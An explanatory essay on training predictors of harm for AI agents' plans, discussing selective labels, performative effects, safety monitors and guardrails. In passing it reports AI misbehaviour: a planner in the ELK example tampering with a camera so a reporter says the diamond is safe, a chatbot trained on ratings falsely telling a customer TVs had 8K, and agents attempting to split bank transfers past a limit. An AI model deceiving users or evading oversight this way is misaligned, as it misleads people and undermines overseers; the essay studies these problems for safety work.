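# Training predictors of harm on outcomes that an agent's own choices produce: selective labels and performative effects

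## Learning to predict harm from what happened afterwards

When an AI agent plans a sequence of actions in advance, someone has to decide whether the plan should go forward. A *reporter*, a second model that estimates the probability that a plan will cause a particular harm, such as a deleted database or a spilled chemical, can help with that decision. The obvious training data for a reporter are *hindsight labels*, which record whether the harm occurred after earlier plans were carried out. These labels exist only for plans that somebody chose to execute, a problem known as *selective labels*. They also change when people act on the reporter's warnings, a problem studied as *performative prediction*. Researchers usually study both problems in courts, hospitals and lending.

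### How an agent chooses a plan

The agent compares plans using a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from a plan. 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), an overview in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the brain keeps a small-scale model of reality and rehearses on it. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an agent a learned simulation of a car-racing game, in which it could practise without driving in the game itself. 科技日报 reports that H-JEPA, a world model that the company AMI Labs released in October 2026, raised the share of successful plans in a simulated maze task from 18% to 73%.

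A current robot system shows the steps. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, start with an encoder that turns camera images into a long list of numbers, the *latent state*. A predictor takes the latent state and one candidate action and outputs the next latent state. Feeding each output back in as the next input produces an imagined future of $H$ steps. The user supplies a photograph of the finished task, which the encoder turns into a target $z_g$, and the planner then searches for the action sequence

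$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \; \lVert \hat z_{t+H}(a) - z_g \rVert_1 ,$$

that is, the sequence $a$ whose imagined end state $\hat z_{t+H}(a)$ lies closest to the target. In the earlier system that *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes, the robot executes only the first action of the winning sequence and then plans again from what the camera now shows.

That formula has no term for harm, so a sequence of actions that knocks a glass off the table scores as well as one that doesn't, provided the glass was outside the goal photograph. The search can also make harm more likely. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a planner tends to favour actions whose results the world model predicts too optimistically. In their example, a robot is approaching a hidden obstacle. If the model has lost track of the obstacle, it predicts a clear path, and the planner favours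 that path.

### What a reporter adds

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduced the reporter through an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI does. Its predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible action sequence, and outputs the video that the camera would show next. People rate such videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search picks the action sequence whose predicted video the model rates highest. This fails when the search finds a sequence that tampers with the camera or swaps the diamond for a fake, because the predicted video still looks perfect.

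But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The reporter is an extra output branch that shares this computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. In a plan-screening system, the question is how likely a given harm is. *Screening* here means that a reporter, a person or both decide whether to execute a plan, change it or reject it.

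A *direct translator* is a reporter that reports what the world model's information implies about harm. Suppose the world model tracks what occupies each point in space, while people think in categories such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator converts the diamond's coordinates into one of these categories. If the coordinates lie outside the building, it reports a theft, whatever the camera shows.

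A *human simulator* is a reporter that works out what a person would conclude from the action sequence and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters agree when the thief is clumsy, but when the fake is flawless, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. A reporter's training labels partly determine which of the two it becomes.

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a narrower system of this kind on the world model of a robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles. They trained a classifier on the model's latent state to distinguish scenes with spilled sweets from those without. They then used futures simulated by the world model to find earlier states from which a spill is unavoidable, such as just after the arm has pulled the bottom of the bag up too fast.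 A safety controller takes over when the arm is about to enter such a state. Across their experiments, the monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984 (1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms), and safety violations fell by 63.6% compared with a controller trained only to imitate demonstrations.

A reporter of this kind cannot recover information that the world model has discarded. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove a simple case of this. If the encoder maps a safe scene and a hazardous one to the same latent state, any filter that reads only that state and the action must classify both the same way, and so gets one wrong. A filter tuned to miss almost no hazards will therefore block some safe actions. In their navigation task, the filter that used a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels blocked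 the fewest safe actions of the three designs compared.

Predictors of harm have had more mixed results with software agents. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one language model propose actions in digital office workflows and another predict their consequences. A gate sent back any action whose predicted consequences looked unsafe. With GLM-5.3-Flash in both roles, the gate raised the safety score from 64.4 to 74.5 out of 100, but task completion dropped from 85.7 to 77.3. When the agent received the same kind of prediction only as advice, its safety score fell slightly, to 62.5. The predictions also got worse at longer horizons. Reviewers have trouble foreseeing late harm too, which is one reason to label actions after their outcomes are known.

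### Why outcomes look better than opinions

The alternative to a hindsight label is a reviewer's verdict before the plan runs. That verdict is a prediction, and the AI under review can influence it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed this danger in shopping chatbots. A simulated customer asked a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot could see, chose one or none, and rated the service. Training the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation raised satisfaction but lowered the customer's real benefit until it was negative. One chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when none did.

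When the researchers then showed the evaluator a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for the rating, real benefit rose during training and ended positive. They explain that a rating given in advance depends on the customer's beliefs, which the chatbot has just shaped, whereas the outcome depends on the product. A planner that searches for plans a reviewer will approve faces the same pressure to influence the reviewer's beliefs. The experiment is better evidence for this reasoning than for any particular set of records, because a language model simulated both the customer and the outcomes during training.

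Real events can also serve as labels. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 32 billion parameters on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news. The model received only articles published before a cutoff date, gave a probability, and was rewarded according to what then happened. A second language model read later news to establish the outcomes, so no person had to label anything by hand. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times its size without this training scored 0.211.

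The case for hindsight labels is strong because they record events, need little human labour, and train better forecasters. But Turtel and colleagues state a condition, that the outcomes are independent of the model. A language model's forecast doesn't affect an election or a court ruling, but its forecast about a plan helps determine whether the plan goes ahead and with what precautions.

### Two ways in which the record goes wrong

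A little notation makes the problem exact. For each proposed plan, let

- $X$ stand for everything recorded about the plan before the decision, such as its actions and the world model's predictions;
- $D = 1$ if someone executes the plan, and $D = 0$ if not;
- $Y(1) = 1$ if the plan would cause the harm when executed, and $Y(1) = 0$ if it would not.

Every plan has a value of $Y(1)$, including the plans that reviewers reject, because $Y(1)$ describes what would happen if $D = 1$. The record contains that value only for plans where $D$ was in fact 1. A reporter used for screening should estimate the chance that $Y(1) = 1$ given $X$ for any plan the agent might propose.

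*Selective labels* are labels that exist only when an earlier decision let the outcome happen. The standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), is bail, where a judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Outcomes are missing for only one of the two kinds of disagreement between a model and human decision-makers. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls this problem from work for a small-loans company. When loan officers approved an application that the company's model would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. When the officers refused an application that the model would have approved, there was no loan and so nothing to check. A plan reporter has the same problem. Records can show that it is too strict about plans that reviewers allowed,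 but not whether it is too lenient about plans that reviewers stopped, where leniency would be most dangerous.

Missing labels would do less damage if the decision to execute depended only on $X$, but often it doesn't. D'Amour writes of "intangibles" that affect a human decision but are never recorded in the data. We call them *unrecorded information*, meaning what the person screening a plan knew but the training data do not contain.

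The robot experiments mostly avoid this problem. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately included unsafe demonstrations in their data, and in one simulated driving task they let a car take random actions and labelled every resulting scene from the simulator's state. They could let $D = 1$ for bad plans too, because spilled sweets do little harm and simulated crashes do none. This approach does not carry over to serious harms, since nobody runs a plan that looks likely to wipe a hospital's records just to obtain the label.

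The second bias affects plans that do go ahead. A *performative prediction* changes the outcome it predicts, because people or systems act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default for an applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk further.

The bank's forecast helps to make itself true, but warnings about plans will more often help to prevent the harm they predict. Suppose a reporter gives a plan a 40% chance of losing data, the reviewer makes a backup first, and the plan runs without loss. The backup is a *safeguard*, a protective step taken in response to a warning while the plan goes ahead. The log now records an executed plan with no harm, and a reporter retrained on that log learns that such plans are safe. In the notation, $Y(1)$ is no longer a single quantity.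 Treating it as one requires that harm depend on whether the plan runs and not on how the decision came about. A warning that leads to a backup breaks that assumption, because "executed" now covers plans with and without the backup.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. A software agent proposes 1,000 changes to a company's servers, and the harm is a customer outage. Human reviewers screen every plan and don't yet have a reporter to advise them.

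The reviewers consider 800 of the plans ordinary, and 5% of these would cause an outage if executed. They know of a warning sign for each of the other 200, and 50% of those would cause an outage if executed. For example, a reviewer might have heard from a colleague that another team is halfway through a repair on the same machines. The warning signs are unrecorded information, so $X$ looks the same for all 1,000 plans.

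| | Plans proposed | Would cause harm if executed | Executed ($D=1$) | Not executed ($D=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 5% | 760 | 40 |
| With the warning sign | 200 | 50% | 20 | 180 |

The reviewers are good but not perfect. They execute 760 of the ordinary plans and 20 of the plans with the sign, so the company's log contains 780 hindsight labels. For each of the other 220 plans, the log contains the proposal and the rejection, but the outcome field is empty.

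## Tracing how a plan gets its label and choosing what to predict

In a log of an agent's plans, an empty outcome field can mean that a reviewer rejected the plan, that the agent gave up halfway or that nobody checked. A field marked "no harm" is ambiguous too, because the plan may have been safe or somebody may have stepped in to prevent harm. Before training on the log, a team has to know what happened to each plan between its proposal and the recording of its outcome.

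In another invented example, an agent proposes to move a customer database by copying it to a new disk, pointing the website to the copy and deleting the original. The possible harm is permanent loss of customer data. The table follows the plan and lists what the company should log at each step so that an analyst can later repair the label or at least know what it describes.

| Step | What happens to the label | What to log |
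|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes the plan | Alternatives that the planner dropped never get a label | The original plan in full, and everything the reporter could read at that moment |
| The reporter scores it | From here on, the outcome can depend on the score | The score, the reporter's version, and who saw the score |
| A reviewer screens it | A rejected plan gets no label | Who decided, why, and the chance that such a plan would go ahead |
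| The agent revises it | The outcome belongs to the revision, and the original has none | Every version, linked to the one before |
| The agent executes all or part of it | An unfinished plan can look harmless because the dangerous action never ran | The actions taken, and where and why they stopped |
| Someone protects or halts it | The outcome describes the plan with that help | The safeguard or halt, its time, what prompted it, and whether the safeguard turned out to be needed |
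| Staff watch for harm for a limited time | Late harm counts as no harm | The date of the last check |
| A person or a script records the result | "Unknown" can turn into "no harm" | Harm, no harm or unknown, and the check that settled it |

The chance of execution is the hardest entry to fill in. If software decides by a rule with a random element, it can log the probability. A human reviewer has no such number, so the log should show who was on duty and what they saw. Analysts can then estimate the chance from how often reviewers approve similar plans. The reviewer's written reason can also capture information that would otherwise go unrecorded, such as the fact that another team is repairing the same machines.

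The log should have a separate field for whether a safeguard was needed, because this can recover the label the plan would have had without the safeguard. Suppose the reviewer orders a backup, the move corrupts the database, and an engineer restores the backup. The company has lost no data, but it now knows that it would have without the backup. If nobody ever needs the backup, the plan would have been harmless anyway. This works only for safeguards that repair damage afterwards. If the reviewer moves the job to a quiet hour at night and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell from the log what would have happened at noon.

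Halted plans need a rule of their own. In medicine, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, worked through the equivalent problem of patients who start a treatment partway through a study. Let $T$ be the time at which harm occurs, $V$ the time at which someone halts the plan, and $h$ the end of the observation period. An analyst can count a halt as if it were harm, which gives

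$$P(\min(T,V)\le h \mid X).$$

That is reasonable if people halt plans only when harm is imminent, but it also turns every nervous halt into a harm. Alternatively, the analyst can count only harm that comes before any halt:

$$P(T\le h,\; T<V \mid X).$$

Both numbers depend on how readily people halt plans, so both go wrong when a more cautious team takes over.

The problem in the last row of the table occurs in real data sets, even though it sounds trivial. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues analysed hospital data in which 91% of pneumonia patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. The zero meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed that it was normal. Using 0 in a log for both "no harm" and "nobody looked" would mix up the labels in the same way.

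### The same path in current software agents

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave a computer-using agent 45 ordinary desktop tasks, each with a hidden trap. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser, and a careless shortcut would delete other history as well. Before the agent executes an action, a second model, the guardrail, evaluates it using the user's instruction and the current screen. A blocked action is never executed, so it has a verdict from the guardrail but no observed outcome. The agent then gets a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state. After three blocked proposals, the run ends and counts as unsuccessful.

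The researchers ran the tasks both with and without the guardrail. Without it, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely (62.2% and 37.8%). With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely (33.3%), and two runs were stopped. One of the two stopped tasks had ended unsafely without the guardrail, and the other had ended safely. A real deployment produces only the guarded run, so its log would not show this difference.

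*OSGuard* also includes 324 single actions that human annotators labelled using the same information that the guardrail gets. These labels cover actions that nobody should execute, but they are opinions formed in advance, not hindsight labels.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) predicts the consequences of each action before the agent takes it. A language model, acting as the world model, describes the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists the safety rules that the action would break. A fixed formula turns that list into a risk score. The agent may choose only among actions that score at or below a threshold. If there are none, it revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

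The system is meant for delayed harm. In a case Chen and colleagues observed, an agent changes a computer's built-in Python version to get one project running. The project works, but the change breaks other services that relied on the old version, and recovery may require reinstalling the operating system. If staff stop watching once the project runs, they will record no harm.

Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller predictor, SafePred-8B, on about 1,500 examples, with larger models' predictions as the training targets instead of observed outcomes. This avoids missing labels, since a larger model can predict the outcome of any proposed action. But SafePred-8B can't learn from these examples about harms that the larger models failed to predict.

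Zhao and colleagues tested their gate on three models besides GLM-5.3-Flash, in both office workflows and simulated household tasks. For GPT-5.6-Terra in the office workflows, the gate raised safety adherence from 72.51 to 78.29 out of 100 but cut task completion from 89.81 to 85.15. In the household tasks, the same model's rate of confirmed safe successes fell from 27.5% to 26%, and the share of its actions that failed roughly doubled. Averaged across models, runs with the gate used more than six times as many tokens per office task as runs without predictions.

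One of their control experiments shows why a log must record how much of a plan the agent finished. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, the researchers reversed the predictions, so the gate received risky forecasts as safe and safe ones as risky. Safety adherence was 90.1, compared with 85.1 with the real predictions, but task completion fell to 13.7. Adherence was probably higher because an agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. A reporter trained on such runs could mistake unfinished plans for safe ones.

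In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues had seven models predict risk in recorded runs. For a forecast made at action $t$ about the action $h$ places along, counting the current one as the first, the label is

$$y_{t,h} = y^{\tau}_{t+h-1},$$

where $\tau$ is the recorded run and $y^{\tau}_{k}$ is 1 if its $k$-th action was risky. In their illustration, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version that contains personal identifiers, and then acknowledges the result. Seen from the first action, the label at $h=3$ is 1. Had the agent removed the identifiers before publishing, the label would have been 0, although the first action and everything known at that moment were the same.

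The label for a later step depends on what the agent happened to do next. Part of the drop in performance at longer horizons may therefore come from the difficulty of predicting the agent's next moves, rather than the consequences of a given move. A reporter that scores a complete plan avoids some of this difficulty, because the plan fixes the later actions. If the agent replans as it goes, the log has to record which agent was acting and what it did. The researchers also leave out steps that have no later record. In the log of a gated agent, the gate would end many runs early, so the missing steps would not be a random sample.

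A blocked action still provides useful data, because it shows what the agent attempted. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. The researchers counted attempted violations in a version that blocked forbidden transfers, and completed violations in a version that allowed them. When the task required arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the first version and completed one in 41% of cases in the second.

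The gap doesn't show that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the agent's unsafe intentions, as Yu and colleagues conclude, because the 41% comes from the version in which nothing blocked the transfers. The agent also behaved differently in the two versions, so subtracting one rate from the other mixes two sets of runs. In the example they print, the same request led to a single transfer of $2,000 in one version and two transfers of $1,000 in the other. The distinction is still worth keeping. Screening doesn't erase an attempt, so a log can record one for every blocked action. But an attempt shows only that the agent tried to break a rule, not that harm would have followed, so the log needs separate fields for attempts and harm.

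### Four things the reporter could predict

Even a complete log leaves open what a forecast such as "40% chance of losing data" refers to. Let $s$ stand for a safeguard, with $s=0$ for none, and let $Y(1,s)$ be 1 if the plan would cause the harm when executed under that safeguard. Let $Y^{r}$ be what finally happens if people see the forecast $r$ and respond as they usually do, counting a rejected plan as no harm. The reporter could then have any of these targets:

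- *Harm without intervention*, $P(Y(1,0)=1\mid X)$: the chance of harm if the agent executes the plan as proposed and nobody steps in.
- *Harm under a safeguard*, $P(Y(1,s)=1\mid X)$: the chance of harm if the agent executes the plan with a stated protection.
- *Harm after the warning*, $P(Y^{r}=1\mid X)$: the chance of harm once people have seen the forecast and acted on it.
- *Recorded harm*, $P(Y=1\mid X, D=1)$: the frequency of harm among the plans that went ahead, with whatever protection each of them had.

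These numbers can be very different. Suppose the company has 1,000 database moves with the same $X$. Without protection 40% of them would lose data, and with a backup 2% would. The reporter shows 40% each time. Reviewers, who know nothing about the moves beyond $X$, reject 300, order a backup for 600 and let 100 run unprotected. The moves with a backup produce 12 losses and the unprotected ones 40. Harm without intervention is 40%, harm under a backup is 2%, harm after the warning is 52 in 1,000 or 5.2%, and recorded harm is 52 in 700 or 7.4%.

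Someone deciding whether a plan needs protection, or should run at all, needs to know what harm it would do if no one intervened. Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) reach the same conclusion about treatment. Of the prediction targets they compare, only the risk if treatment never starts can inform the decision to start it, because the others reflect past treatment practice. The definition of the target must state exactly what the harm is, the date by which it must occur, and what counts as intervening. If the company backs up every server each night regardless of any warning, the nightly backup is part of the baseline.

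Predicting harm under different safeguards helps a reviewer choose between them. A safeguard's benefit is the difference between the harm without intervention and the harm with the safeguard, and it need not be largest for the riskiest plans. A backup that lowers one plan's risk from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 1% does more good on the second plan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction for public services, where an agency can help the people at highest risk or those who would benefit most.

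Adding the safeguard to the reporter's inputs and switching it on and off can give a misleading estimate of this target. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a New Zealand heart-disease model. For a woman who smokes and takes medicine for high blood pressure, the model predicted a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medicine entry to "no" lowered the prediction to 8%. The medicine most likely did not cause the difference, because doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include. Reviewers likewise order backups for the plans that worry them, so a backup can appear to make a plan more dangerous.

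A manager can use a forecast of harm after the warning to estimate how many incidents to expect, and so how many engineers to keep on call, but it is a poor guide to a single plan. The 5.2% in the example is low because people responded to a forecast of 40%. A reviewer who skipped the backup because of the low figure would bring the risk back to 40%. For some plans, any forecast of harm after the warning becomes wrong once people act on it.

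Recorded harm is the easiest to estimate because it requires only a count. It is useful for reporting past incidents, and for predicting next month's if the mix of plans, the reviewers and the safeguards stay the same. Liu and colleagues warn that a risk model trained on pooled records becomes unreliable when the decisions behind those records change.

Medical researchers often build a model for one of these targets and recommend it for another. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of models for Covid-19, found that 64% of the papers recommended their model for decisions without an analysis suited to that purpose. Van Geloven and colleagues (2024) describe a review of models for treatment with a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 studies in that review used only patients who had received the treatment, yet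 the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide whether to start it. A team makes the same mistake if it trains a reporter on executed plans and then uses it to decide which plans to execute.

Harm without intervention also has a weakness as a prediction target, because the forecast may change how carefully someone carries out the plan. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss doctors who become complacent after hearing that a patient will do well in hospital. They expect such effects to be small when the person who decides on the treatment does not also give it. That condition holds when a reviewer screens a plan and an agent then executes it, but only if the agent doesn't read the forecast too. This is another reason to log who saw the forecast.

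### The pneumonia model

A well-known case of a wrong target comes from a mid-1990s research project that tested whether machine learning could tell which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely stay home. One program learned the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues explain that the pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Two decades later, the researchers trained a newer kind of model on 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 1,542 had died, and found the same pattern.

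In the terms used here, intensive care is a safeguard and home treatment is the case without one. The records showed whether patients died under the care they got, which for patients with asthma was mostly $Y(1,s)$ with a very strong $s$. But the admission decision depended on $Y(1,0)$, the outcome at home. As Zezulka and Genin explain, the model's forecast meant that the patient was at low risk "if you proceed as usual", but a doctor would take it to mean low risk whatever the hospital did. Sending these patients home because of that forecast would have removed the intensive care that kept their risk low.

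Ordinary testing could not reveal the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. In the 2015 comparison, the most accurate of the five models contained the asthma pattern. The researchers found the pattern because they could read the model's terms one by one, and they proposed setting the asthma term to zero or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They suspected that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed protective for the same reason.

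*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) criticises this repair. The model's predictions were sound for usual hospital care, and changing a weight by hand does not turn them into predictions about home care. Caruana and colleagues can fairly reply that a readable model at least lets people notice the problem. The original project had rejected its more accurate neural networks because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they contained. But readability helps little with a reporter that reads a world model's latent state, where there is no asthma term to find or change, so the team has to choose the right target before training.

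People who agree on this diagnosis can still disagree about the prediction target. Tal argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) that the model should have predicted the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care. Zezulka and Genin object that a doctor deciding on admission needs to know what would happen under outpatient treatment. They are right about that decision, since a patient might do well on an ordinary ward and badly at home. Likewise, a reviewer deciding whether to let a plan run unprotected needs to know its risk with no protection, not its risk under some average level of protection.

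Even if the developers had chosen the right target, they would have had no outcomes for patients treated at home. Their data came from patients in hospital, and they assumed that anyone with a low risk of dying there would also have a low risk at home. That assumption was false for patients with asthma, but they could not have discovered this from their data.

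## What a reporter learns when only executed plans have labels

In the invented server example, the 760 ordinary plans that ran caused 38 outages, and the 20 with a warning sign that ran caused 10. The log therefore contains 48 outages in 780 executed plans, or 6.2%. Since $X$ is the same for every plan, a reporter trained on this log will assign every plan a 6.2% risk.

If the company had executed all 1,000 plans, 140 of them (40 + 100), or 14%, would have caused an outage. Of the 220 plans that reviewers rejected, 92 (42%) would have caused one. The reporter's estimate is less than half the average risk of a proposed plan and about a seventh of the average risk of a rejected one.

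More data of the same sort won't fix this, because training on 780,000 executed plans would only make the reporter more confident in its 6.2% estimate. Testing it on held-out executed plans won't reveal the problem either, because 6.2% of those cause outages too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained only on observed outcomes learns to predict recorded harm, which here is the right risk for a plan that these reviewers have already approved. If the company replaced the reviewers with the reporter and executed every plan with a predicted risk below 10%, all 1,000 plans would run and outages would rise from 48 to 140.

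### The size of the gap

For plans with the same $X$, let $e = P(D=1\mid X)$ be the share that reviewers execute. Let $p_1 = P(Y(1)=1\mid X, D=1)$ be the risk among executed plans and $p_0 = P(Y(1)=1\mid X, D=0)$ the risk that the rejected plans would have carried. If the executed plans ran without safeguards, $p_1$ is the recorded rate of harm. The risk of a proposed plan is the weighted average of the two:

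$$P(Y(1)=1\mid X) = e\,p_1 + (1-e)\,p_0 .$$

Subtracting $p_1$ from both sides gives the amount by which the log understates the risk:

$$P(Y(1)=1\mid X) - P(Y=1\mid X, D=1) = (1-e)(p_0 - p_1).$$

In the example, this is 0.22 × (41.8% − 6.2%), or 7.8 percentage points, which is the difference between 14% and 6.2%.

The gap disappears if reviewers execute every plan with that $X$, because then $1-e=0$. It also disappears if $p_0 = p_1$, meaning that the rejected and executed plans were equally dangerous. That happens when reviewers decide from $X$ alone, when they decide at random, or when their unrecorded information has nothing to do with harm. For example, if reviewers reject half of all plans late on a Friday because they want to leave early, there are fewer labels, but the remaining labels aren't biased unless Friday plans are riskier.

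The gap can also be negative. Suppose reviewers approve urgent repairs more readily because customers are waiting, and urgent repairs go wrong more often than others. The executed plans are then more dangerous than the rest, and if the log doesn't record urgency, the reporter overestimates the risk of the plans that weren't executed. Whoever trains the reporter therefore needs to know why reviewers rejected plans as well as how many they rejected.

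When reviewers try to prevent harm, the log becomes more misleading as they get better at it. The table compares different reviewers on the same 1,000 plans, whose true average risk is 14%.

| How reviewers choose | Plans executed | Outages | Risk in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| They pick 780 plans at random | 780 | about 109 | 14% |
| They usually spot the warning sign | 780 | 48 | 6.2% |
| They always spot the warning sign | 800 | 40 | 5% |
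| They foresee every outage | 860 | 0 | 0% |

A reporter trained on the last log would predict that none of the agent's plans could cause an outage. The best possible reviewers would block every plan that would cause one, so the log would contain no examples from which the reporter could learn to recognize danger.

If reviewers record the warning sign whenever they see it, the sign becomes part of $X$. The log then contains 38 outages in 760 ordinary plans and 10 in the 20 plans with the sign, so the reporter can learn both risks correctly. The second estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, because it uses only 20 plans. Those plans are in the log only because the reviewers sometimes made mistakes.

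### Which mistakes come to light

While well-informed people screen the plans, the reporter underestimates the harm in those they reject. The error doesn't appear in the log because rejected plans, like refused loans, have no recorded outcomes. It appears when people screen less and such plans are executed.

When the reporter does the screening itself, its decisions depend only on $X$, so no unrecorded information biases the log. But a reporter with a fixed limit executes every plan that it scores below the limit and none above it. If it underestimates harm and executes the plans, the recorded harm corrects the estimate, but if it overestimates harm and blocks them, it never observes the outcomes that would have shown the error.

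Suppose an agent proposes 100 kinds of plan, each with a true risk of 5%. The company runs each kind 20 times, and the reporter then rejects any kind with a recorded risk of 15% or more. By chance alone, about seven or eight kinds will have caused harm at least three times. The company never runs them again, so their recorded risk never falls back towards 5%.

If another 100 kinds of plan have a true risk of 25%, about nine of them will have caused harm at most twice and will pass. But they will keep running, and the next 20 runs of each will cause about five more harms, which is usually enough to push the recorded risk above the limit. So the reporter's lasting errors are mostly false alarms. Correcting missed dangers this way is tolerable for outages that engineers can repair in an hour, but much less so for irreversible harms, because the reporter corrects its error only after more harm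 has occurred.

The two errors can occur one after the other in the server example. The reporter replaces the reviewers and scores every plan at 6.2%, which is below its 10% limit, so all 1,000 plans run. The company suffers 140 outages, 92 more than under the reviewers, and retrains the reporter on the new log. The reporter now scores every plan at 14% and rejects them all, although 800 of every 1,000 carry a risk of only 5%. If engineers later make the servers sturdier and the average risk falls to 4%, the reporter will still score every plan at 14%, because no plans run and there are no new outcomes to show the improvement.

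### When reviewers always agree

In the server example, reviewers executed at least a few plans with the warning sign. *Overlap* is the condition that every kind of plan has some chance of being executed, or $P(D=1\mid X) > 0$ for every $X$. Without overlap, some kinds of plan are never executed, and $P(Y=1\mid X, D=1)$ is undefined for them. The reporter will still output a number for such a plan, but that number is based on executed plans that resemble it.

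De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that overlap rarely holds under selective labels, because decision-makers are trying to predict the same outcome as the model. They decide easier cases more consistently, which makes those cases less likely ever to get a label. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants would have to predict their outcomes using data on people accused of other crimes.

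The equivalent for a software agent might be a plan that deletes the only backup before copying the database. Every competent reviewer rejects it. The log contains many harmless deletions of old files and many harmless copies, so a reporter could easily predict from these that the plan is safe. Another reporter with the same accuracy on executed plans could predict that it is dangerous, and the log would contain no evidence for choosing between them. Recording everything the reviewers know would not help, because there would still be no executed plan of this kind.

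Disagreement between reviewers is therefore useful, because when one reviewer approves a plan that another would stop, the log gets a label for a doubtful plan. A strict rule that all reviewers follow may prevent more harm, but the reporter can then only extrapolate to the plans that the rule blocks.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much this matters with records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with more than 800 variables for each. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate, and only for those could the researchers see whether a child was placed outside the home within two years. One model predicted the workers' decisions and another predicted placement. In the real data, both models mostly gave low scores to the referrals that workers were very likely to dismiss.

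The researchers then altered the data so that workers investigated only calls with a very high predicted chance of selection, and every dismissed call was harmless. A placement model trained on the investigated calls now overestimated the risk of calls that workers would confidently and correctly dismiss. This error appeared only when the test included dismissed calls.

Hotline workers leave apparently harmless cases without labels, whereas plan reviewers leave out the apparently harmful ones. A reporter that extrapolates from approved plans is therefore more likely to make the opposite mistake and call dangerous plans safe. Without overlap, the log can't be used to check whether a reporter is right, although the real hotline data show that extrapolation can go well. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' unanimous verdict as the missing label, which works only if the experts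 are right when they agree.

### The planner selects too

By the time a reviewer sees a plan, the agent has chosen it from many candidates, often because the world model or the reporter scored it well. This selection introduces a bias even if each score is right on average.

Suppose the agent considers 100 plans, each with a true risk of 10%. The reporter's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For a plan picked at random, the expected estimate is 10%. But the agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate, and the lowest of 100 such estimates is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean:

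$$10\% - 2.5 \times 3\% \approx 2.5\%.$$

With three candidates, the lowest risk estimate would average about 7.5%, and with 1,000 candidates about 0.3%. Searching more candidates lowers the chosen plan's estimated risk on average, but its actual risk is still 10%.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described this effect for business decisions, where the chosen project tends to turn out worse than its estimate. The general argument is short. Let $r(a)$ be the true risk of plan $a$, let $\hat r(a)$ be an estimate that is right on average, and let $\hat a$ be the plan with the lowest estimate. Then

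$$E[\hat r(\hat a)] = E\big[\min_a \hat r(a)\big] \;\le\; \min_a r(a) \;\le\; E[r(\hat a)].$$

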